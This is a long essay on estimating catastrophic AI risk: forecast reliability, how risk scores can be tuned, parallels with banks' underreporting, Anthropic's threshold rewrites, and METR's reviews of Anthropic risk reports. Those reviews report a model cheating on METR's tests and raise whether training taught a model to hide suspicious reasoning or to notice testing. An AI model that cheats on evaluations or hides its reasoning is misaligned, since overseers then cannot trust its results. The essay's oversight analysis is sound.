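The physicist Richard Feynman found an even wider disagreement when he investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

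NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of two or more losses would have been about 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate. The Challenger accident may have influenced some of the estimates, since Feynman reported them afterward, so the 110 later flights are a fairer test. NASA lost one shuttle in those flights. The chance of at least one loss would have been 67% at the engineers' rate and about 0.1% at the managers' rate.

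Even this record measures the risk only roughly. Two losses in 135 flights are consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 20. The record rules out the managers' number because that number was wrong by a factor of more than 100, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 50 from one of 1 in 100.

The people responsible for keeping the Shuttle programme going gave a much lower figure than the engineers closest to the hardware. That is a reason to ask an AI company's engineers for their own estimates as well as the official one, though the engineers could still be wrong. Shuttle engineers had seen the vehicle fly many times and its parts come back damaged, whereas nobody has comparable experience with a model that could cause mass deaths.

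### Are extinction forecasts too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on the probability of human extinction from AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- By counting similar past events, as a car insurer does. Extinction from AI has no similar events.
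- By calculating from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, whose small impacts are common enough to show how often large ones should happen. There is no such theory of technological progress and politics.
- By asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the top quarter of AI experts gave at least 12% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the bottom quarter of superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the chart.

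A good record on other questions would not solve the problem, they say, because a forecaster could overstate every rare danger by a factor of thousands and still have an excellent record. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a standard scoring rule would need on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

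That result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. An evaluator who looked only at rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events with a true chance of one in a million, probably none would happen, and by the 3/n rule that would be evidence that 1% was too high. So overestimates of rare dangers can be detected in principle, but nobody has 300 dangers similar enough to AI extinction for the result to carry over.

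Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is unlimited, which makes a high guess safer than a low one. They acknowledge reasons forecasters might guess too low, but set these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate.

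They accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions, and they support forecasting nearer events such as benchmark results or economic effects. For governments, they recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible, which is a sensible way to avoid relying on a number. But they also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Supporting that claim requires comparing the risk with and without a policy, which takes some of the knowledge they say nobody has.

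### Separating weak evidence from evidence of safety

A single probability can hide how much its author doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a CSET brief, proposes two further quantities from an established branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

His example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. As you see more sides, Belief and Plausibility get closer, and once you have seen all six they both equal the probability.

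For AI, Lohn would have experts divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Two experts could then give the same 25% probability, calculated from the evidence alone, for very different reasons:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who claims to know enough | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
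| Expert who knows almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Better evidence would probably change the second expert's mind but not the first's. The same approach can also show what a disagreement is about. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had much more evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups for these quantities, so we don't know whether this explains their disagreement.

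Combining experts is harder. Suppose that one is 15% confident in a catastrophe, another is 20% confident, and they have independent evidence. If the rest of each expert's 100% is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the usual formula, Dempster's rule, gives

(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 4.2%

The second answer is lower than either expert's estimate because the formula in effect assumes that both experts started at 50% and then found evidence of safety. If both had instead started at 10%, their evidence would have raised their estimates, and ordinary probability theory would give a combined estimate of about 28%. An analyst who asks only for the final percentages can't tell which calculation is right.

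Lohn describes his method as another attempt "to quantify the unknowable" and says its purpose is to help people think and communicate. He does not claim that it is more accurate. He would still ask experts for a probability, but would add one question about the evidence for a catastrophe and another about the evidence against it. A decision-maker would still need a rule for acting on the answers. A government that acted on Plausibility alone would have to treat nearly every unstudied danger as urgent.

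### The case for giving a number anyway

Advocates of quantification reply that a decision implies a number even if nobody states one. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring $10 billion in benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the developer weighs the two and releases the model, it is acting as if the chance of the model causing a catastrophe were below 1%. The decision implies only an upper limit, since the developer might believe the chance is 0.9% or one in a billion. But once the limit is explicit, others can ask for evidence that the risk is below it.

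A regulator can also enforce a numeric limit more easily than one described in words. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and inspectors can ask a plant's owner for the calculation. But the limit's usefulness depends on the rules for calculating the risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC required owners to do the calculations without setting minimum standards for them.

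Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the strongest demand for numbers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). They wrote the essay for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series that represents its authors' own views. The institute is a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and, like SaferAI, found no stated limit on the risk a company would accept.

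Collman and colleagues argue that the frameworks sound more certain than the evidence allows. Anthropic wrote, for example, that a set of safeguards "is appropriate" for its models, where they would insert "we believe". Companies also often treat a test result as the maximum a model can do, when it is only a minimum because testers may have failed to bring out the model's full abilities. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because researchers did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept that only if the company could show that the risk from persuasion was below some stated level.

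They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of. Each company would also publish how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss something and how much risk it accepts. They expect critics to dispute these numbers, and they say this is largely the point of publishing them. But they give no number for their own view that extinction-level disasters are very likely. The frameworks they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, and at least Anthropic and xAI have since replaced theirs.

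### Which decisions need which numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor would have little reason to object if a company published and explained an estimate for its own model, and Collman and colleagues don't ask anyone to trust an unexplained number. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody can justify a number, and better forecasting can't settle that. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on a government that wants to restrict AI, while Collman and colleagues put it on a developer that wants to continue, because a mistake could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

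A wide range of estimates doesn't always prevent a decision. The sceptics' 0.1% and the worried group's 25% lead to opposite conclusions if a society would accept a 1% chance of extinction from AI, but both exceed the limit if it would accept only 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even the sceptics' figure is a guess and may greatly overstate the risk. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks, including American guidelines for dam safety, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. But those guidelines deal mainly with deaths from a dam failure, while the panel's 10% can include a purely financial loss, which weakens the comparison.

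Ranking risks requires less accuracy than licensing a model because only the order matters, but the differences between scores must still be larger than the error. In the Delphi study, the average severity of the top five risks ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, with three of them tied, so the study gives no good reason to rank any of the five above another. When the researchers asked all 272 experts to name their three main concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

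Deciding whether to release a model requires an estimate of the risk from that model, which a forecast of extinction by 2100 doesn't provide. Estimates for narrow scenarios are more useful for this decision, and people can check parts of them sooner, as with SaferAI's prediction about ransomware attacks. But a year without a disaster would provide little evidence about the risk of a pandemic or a loss of control, because optimists and most pessimists alike would expect such a year.

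## How can a score be tuned to a chosen result?

Nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk against events any time soon, so an assessor who prefers a particular answer can often reach it without writing anything false. Every estimate depends on choices about what to count, how to combine the parts and how to describe the result, and most have several reasonable options that give different answers.

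### What the figure counts

Some of the most important choices come before any estimation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how the planning stage determines which impacts an assessment emphasises and how much risk counts as acceptable.

Leaving a harm out of a total has the same effect as rating it zero. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, for example, graded the danger of persuasive AI from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion, explaining that it did not fit a framework for preventing severe harm, which OpenAI now defined by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. It left the problem to its usage policies and misuse investigations, which have no published thresholds. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of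 artificial intelligence* reports that much of the category returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", in a document OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, and finds little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between.

Anthropic's August report does not list cyberattacks among its three main dangers, although incidents in cybersecurity tests led the company to raise its misalignment rating. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

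Developers also choose which models to cover. If a company runs five models that each add 0.4 percentage points of risk, and reports only on the two it has released, it will publish 0.8% instead of 2%. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires its Risk Reports to cover all public models and any internal models that do large-scale research without human direction. The reports must cover other internal models only if Anthropic decides that their risks could "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report.

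The same policy lets a report's coverage end up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used the full 30 days in August, so it could have left an incident on 16 July for the next report, up to six months later. The company says the gap allows more thorough reports because staff no longer have to incorporate last-minute changes. It may include later events in a report but doesn't promise to cover them all.

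Dividing the risk into pathways gives a further opportunity. Suppose a developer accepts no pathway with a risk above 1% a year and puts the risk from theft of its model at 2.4%. It then splits theft into three pathways:

| Pathway | Annual risk | Below the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | 2.4% | No |
| Theft by criminals | 0.9% | Yes |
| Theft by employees | 0.8% | Yes |
| Theft by foreign states | 0.7% | Yes |

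The three parts still add up to 2.4%, but each is within the limit. Only a limit on the total prevents this. Anthropic has also changed its list of pathways. It used eight in its February and August reports, but six and an "other" category for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic gained nothing from regrouping them, because it rates the total and sets no numerical limit for each pathway.

### How the parts combine

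Once assessors have settled what to count, they still have to turn many judgements into one figure.

| Choice | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Whether failures are independent | Assuming independence can make a joint failure of two safeguards look several times rarer than it is |
| Which experts to ask | In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' |
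| Where each grade begins | A hazard that could kill 500 people drops a grade if "severe" starts at 1,000 deaths instead of 100 |
| How much each factor weighs | A hazard graded 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood averages 3 with equal weights, but 2.2 if likelihood counts for 70% |
| Mean or median | If five experts answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 3% and 20%, the median is 0.5% and the mean is 4.8% |

There are good reasons to use either the median or the mean. The median prevents one expert's extreme estimate from determining the answer, while the mean allows for the possibility that this expert is right.

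Anthropic faced a similar choice in setting a threshold for automated research. Its CoBench test measures the share of past technical problems at the company that a model can diagnose. Anthropic regards 85% as the level at which a model could replace its research staff, and Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mowshowitz reports. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Including them would probably have raised Model 2's score, and even its actual score would have passed a 60% threshold. Removing easy problems is a sensible way to tell strong models apart, but readers then can't interpret the 85% without knowing how Anthropic selected the problems.

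### How the result reads

A developer can report the total risk its models pose (absolute risk) or only the risk they add to a world that already has other companies' models (marginal risk). Suppose terrorists could use any of five equally capable models, each from a different developer, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% as long as at least one is available. Withdrawing any single model would leave the chance at 2%, so all five developers could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero.

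Marginal risk is still reasonable to consider, since withdrawing the model in this example would not prevent any harm. Anthropic allows arguments based on marginal risk but promises to also acknowledge significant absolute risks. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

Words are easier to adjust than numbers. A developer with an estimate of 0.5% could call it "low" or "very low" if neither word has a numerical boundary. It could also keep the estimate and raise the threshold, since a risk of 1.2% exceeds a limit of 1% but not one of 2%.

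### Six small reductions

Small changes to several factors can have a large combined effect. Suppose an analyst multiplies six factors to estimate how often someone will cause a catastrophe with a company's model. Lowering each factor by 30% lowers the estimate by about 88%.

| Factor | First estimate | 30% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 20 | 14 |
| Share that use this company's model | 50% | 35% |
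| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 20% | 14% |
| Chance that the instructions are correct | 30% | 21% |
| Chance of building the weapon | 20% | 14% |
| Chance that nobody contains the attack | 10% | 7% |
| **Catastrophes per year** | **0.012** | **0.0014** |

The result falls by 88%, because

0.7^6 ≈ 0.12

No single change looks large. An expert could defend an estimate of 14% about as easily as one of 20%, and in SaferAI's cyber study the human and simulated estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold. If the company's limit were 1% a year, cutting each factor by 3% of its value, instead of 30%, would be enough to bring the risk from 1.2% to just under 1%.

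The method works in the other direction too. A campaigner who raised every factor by 30% would multiply the result by 4.8.

### Manipulation, motivated reasoning and honest revision

An analyst who lowers six factors may be cheating, fooling themselves or correcting real mistakes. The resulting figure is the same in each case, so a critic has to look at how the analyst reached it.

| | What the assessor did | Evidence that would point to it |
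|---|---|---|
| Deliberate manipulation | Chose inputs they did not believe, to get a result | Messages that name the target first, or a different estimate for private use |
| Motivated reasoning | Believed the inputs, but questioned unwelcome ones harder | Revisions that mostly help the company, stop once the figure passes, and multiply when the stakes rise |
| Honest revision | Changed the inputs for reasons that did not depend on the result | Reasons written down before anyone knew the result, figures from the old and new methods side by side, and some changes that hurt the company |

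Errors that all go in the same direction can be a sign of tuning. If six risk estimates were each equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors were independent, the chance of all six being too low would be 1 in 64. But analysts who share an optimistic outlook can produce the same pattern in good faith. Outsiders can usually see when a developer changed a rule and whom the change helped, but they rarely see the messages or drafts that would show why.

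### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds in 2026. The table paraphrases the wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, and in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

| Threshold | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |
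| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | A model could stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, letting a well-funded team make weapons at least comparable to COVID-19 |

Anthropic changed the research threshold twice. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken "doubling" to mean twice the output per researcher, when the company meant twice the progress in AI capabilities. Doubling progress is the harder standard to meet, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In the company's example, a normal year multiplies "effective scale", a combined measure of computing power and better algorithms, by 9, and a year at double the rate of progress would multiply it by 81.

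In July, Anthropic considered a harder case, in which AI research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools restore the old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but nobody observes any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend may simply continue. That reason is coherent, but it means AI could become responsible for half of all progress without triggering this test.

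The July baseline is also stricter, because progress must now double compared with the fastest extended rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. If that rate multiplied effective scale by 12 a year instead of 9, doubling it would mean multiplying effective scale by 144 a year instead of 81. But Anthropic also added the staff-replacement test as a second way to cross the threshold, and Anthropic needs only to expect a doubling, not observe one.

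The weapons threshold also became harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. Substituting for a leading specialist is a higher bar than giving significant help, but a weapon comparable to COVID-19 is a lower bar than one far worse. Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, which prevents each new model from looking like a small step beyond the last. Its brief explanation for the rewrite was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

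According to The Next Web, the August report states that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might not have met the old one either, because it also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Assessing the same models under both wordings would show whether the rewrite changed the result.

Mowshowitz finds the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable. He considers the new weapons threshold a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to such a weapon. He objects more broadly to changing rules as models approach them. He expects that a developer whose model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless would rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model were obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He doesn't think thresholds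 should be permanent, since companies that can never relax a rule will avoid strict ones, but he wants much stronger grounds for relaxing one.

Anthropic had already replaced an easier threshold in February. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy no longer included that threshold. The change had limited practical effect, because crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it controlled misalignment risk, and it had already promised such reports for its more capable models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the February rewrite as a whole broke promises that many people had relied on. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing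 its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Something similar happened earlier, in 2024, when Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the testing interval to six months. It said the delay had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work.

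Some of the evidence suggests that Anthropic's revisions are honest. The company publishes its old policies, lists the changes and gives reasons for most of them. It added new thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review, though the trust had not used that power by August. Anthropic also made two changes that a company wanting only reassuring figures would not have made. It raised its misalignment rating when its own arguments probably still supported the lower one, and it corrected its February weapons assessment toward higher risk.

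The higher rating did not commit Anthropic to new safeguards, however, because most duties in its policy depend on thresholds, not on whether risk is rated "low" or "very low". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that if Anthropic crosses the research threshold, it must pursue the goals in its public safety roadmap. It would also have to let outsiders review any heavily redacted Risk Report. If it were clearly ahead of its competitors, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained. The company therefore has more to gain from how it words a threshold than a rating. This incentive doesn't show that it acted in bad faith.

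Other developers have made comparable changes, including OpenAI's removal of persuasion. In 2025, xAI dropped draft cyber thresholds that its own model exceeded, and in 2026 it dropped its numerical limits on test results. The public record does not show that a company changed a rule in order to pass it in any of these cases.

### What banks did with their own estimates

There is little direct evidence about AI scores, but economists have studied a similar problem in banking. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners bear losses first. International rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital.

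*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the slow introduction of these rules in Germany as a natural experiment. Supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, so two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both banks had to estimate the firm's chance of defaulting within a year.

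Banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements. This reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%, although losses on those loans were similar or higher. Requirements based on actual default rates would have been an estimated €34.7 billion (76%) higher. The gap was largest where banks gained most from it, for example at banks short of capital, and where the rules gave them more discretion. Banks also charged at least as much interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

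But banks did not significantly lower their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new system. The problem was worst in loans they made after the change. Behn and colleagues therefore doubt that banks simply edited the numbers downwards. They think the new incentives made the models worse at measuring risk. However, they describe the overall result as systematic underreporting and accept that other interpretations are possible.

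Reductions of this size would matter much more in a product of several factors. If an AI developer lowered each of six factors by 22%, their product would fall by 77%. Lowering each by 29% would reduce it by 87%.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared American banks that had lent to the same borrower through a shared loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after the researchers allowed for permanent differences between banks. The effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. These banks' estimates also explained loan prices less well, a sign that they contained less information. In an earlier version of the study, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), banks' average estimates of the chance of default differed by up to one percentage point.

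Disagreement alone doesn't show manipulation. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) also compared nine large American banks' estimates for shared loans. The estimates varied widely, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low, so most of the banks look unreliable rather than biased.

### Trading losses that exceeded the forecast

Banks also estimate their trading risk with a figure called value-at-risk. At the 99% level, it is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should exceed the figure about 0.63 times per quarter, however risky the bank is.

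*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. A breach is a day when a bank's trading loss exceeds the value-at-risk it reported. Banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter, close to the expected number, but the average rose to 1.52 during the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the average.

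Weak banks might simply have had worse models during the crisis. Begley and colleagues tested this by comparing banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. A bank that has just crossed the threshold has less to lose from further breaches because it already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to change so sharply at that point, so the researchers attribute the jump to incentives.

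A bank can lower its reported risk through ordinary technical choices. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank used. Banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. By contrast, Sizova found in another study that banks were slightly more likely to report switching to a model that increased their capital requirement, although the new models then performed worse.

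In 2012, JPMorgan changed how it calculated value-at-risk for its chief investment office, the unit behind the "London Whale" trades, which eventually lost about $6.2 billion. The new method gave a lower figure, which the bank published in its first-quarter results. On 10 May, it restated the figure using its 2011 method. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012), the footnote describing what the figure covered was worded identically in both documents, so a reader who relied on it would not have known that the method had changed. The restatement shows that the choice of method affected the result, but not whether anyone chose the new method because it gave a lower number.

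### What carries over to AI

The banking studies show that discretion and a reason to report low risk can bias banks' risk figures even when supervisors approve the models and penalise bad forecasts. AI developers have at least as much discretion, and few outsiders approve their methods in advance. The bias also grew when banks were under strain. By analogy, an AI developer's figures may deserve the most suspicion when the developer is short of money, behind its rivals or close to a threshold, but nobody has tested this.

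Banks' and AI developers' incentives differ in some ways. A bank's capital requirement responds to small changes in its estimates, while most AI risk ratings trigger nothing automatically, though a developer close to a threshold is in a position more like a bank's. AI companies' staff also have a reason to want accurate estimates that doesn't apply to a banker assessing a loan, since they would be among the victims of a global catastrophe.

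The largest difference is that banks eventually see their losses. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* describes a recent case in which JPMorgan had to hold more capital after its trading losses exceeded its forecasts too often. The number of breaches in 250 days automatically determined the penalty, though bankers blamed volatile markets. A catastrophe estimate has no such check. If the true risk were 1% a year and a developer reported 0.75%, the expected number of catastrophes in a thousand years would be seven or eight instead of ten. Chance alone could easily account for that difference, so even a thousand-year record couldn't reliably expose the error.

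## How can an audit test a score?

An auditor can check the calculation behind a developer's estimate, the evidence for each input and how the developer reached its answer, but cannot wait for a catastrophe to show whether the estimate was right. Most of the experience with such audits so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating each time, though often not with the reasoning behind it.

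| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to questions, one staff interview | Check for confidential information |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to questions | Redaction and veto |
| May 2026 | Automated research with Opus 4.6 | Supporting document, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups | Redaction and veto |
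| October 2026 | Misalignment (August report) | The internal report only | Redaction and veto |
| November 2026 | Automated research (August report) | Internal report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Redaction |

### What the first reviews found

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the review's conclusion would depend on. One was that nobody had penalised the model in training for writing down suspicious reasoning, since such penalties could have taught it to hide that reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

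METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. As Anthropic revised the report, METR's significant objections fell from 6 to 3 and its minor ones from 17 to 9. METR still thought Anthropic overstated how well it could rule out that the model recognised when it was being tested. METR was itself imprecise, calling the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its main text.

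METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But METR was unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, and thought the weakness of those tests also undermined Anthropic's case on three of the eight pathways to harm. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked both models in the same way.

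Anthropic told METR privately that one of its tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also wrote that it was more confident in the rating because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

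### The survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, lists several faults in the survey.

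The lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so the answers could not show that the chance was very low. Employees could also see from the title and introduction which threshold the survey would help to rule in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

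Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Three thought a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic asked these five what they had meant but did not ask the other eleven. METR had no reason to think the company pressed them hard, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. Even a gentle follow-up can bias a result if only one side receives it, because it corrects people who misread the question and answered too high but not those who misread it and answered too low.

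One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published a second version of its review that assumes the correction, but recommends using the original.

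METR also thought the survey left out part of the danger. AI could speed up research enormously without fully replacing a researcher if it did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So in at least two of the five reviews, METR's confidence rested partly on evidence that Anthropic had not presented. Evidence from public use is available only after a company has released a model, so it can't justify the decision to release the model.

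### More access, and a different answer

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers called their October review "relatively lightweight". They questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but it will rarely find evidence that the developer left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

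METR had far more information in November. Anthropic supplied internal data over about eleven weeks and let METR interview staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL, METR also found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

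Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for progress to double, so METR's range includes values on both sides of the threshold. The comparison is also inexact because METR's estimate describes the autumn, not mid-July, and uses a different baseline from Anthropic's. It is fair to call it "plausible" on this evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, although Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' findings as showing that it already had.

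METR and Anthropic could therefore agree on the rating and still differ over the threshold, which matters more for what Anthropic has to do.

### Auditing an estimate of 0.4%

METR was mostly reviewing words. A numerical estimate lets an auditor do more, as an invented example shows. A developer reports a 0.4% chance that someone will use its model to cause a catastrophe in the coming year. Its limit is 1%. The figure is a product of three factors:

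0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4%

The 0.1 is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The first 0.2 is the chance that anyone makes a serious attempt during the year, and the second is the chance that an attacker who gets past the safeguards causes a catastrophe.

The auditor starts by recomputing the result and tracing each input to its source. Here the arithmetic is correct, and the first factor comes from a trial in which trained testers posed as attackers and got past the safeguards in 100 of 1,000 attempts. The auditor should repeat some of that trial, because small choices can change such results. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that a score can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and even on how the answer options are arranged. The company recommends that developers document their test settings so that others can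 reproduce the results.

The next step is to find out which inputs could change the decision. Because the factors multiply, raising any one of them 2.5-fold would bring the risk to the 1% limit, but some are more likely than others to be wrong by that much.

| Factor | Reported | Basis | Range the evidence allows | Risk at the top of that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets past the safeguards | 10% | 1,000 trials | 8% to 12% | 0.48% |
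| Someone makes a serious attempt | 20% | Expert judgement | 5% to 50% | 1% |
| The attacker then causes a catastrophe | 20% | Expert judgement | 2% to 50% | 1% |

The auditor should therefore spend most of their time on the evidence for the two 20% figures. The risk would reach the limit if one figure rose to 50% or both rose to about 32%.

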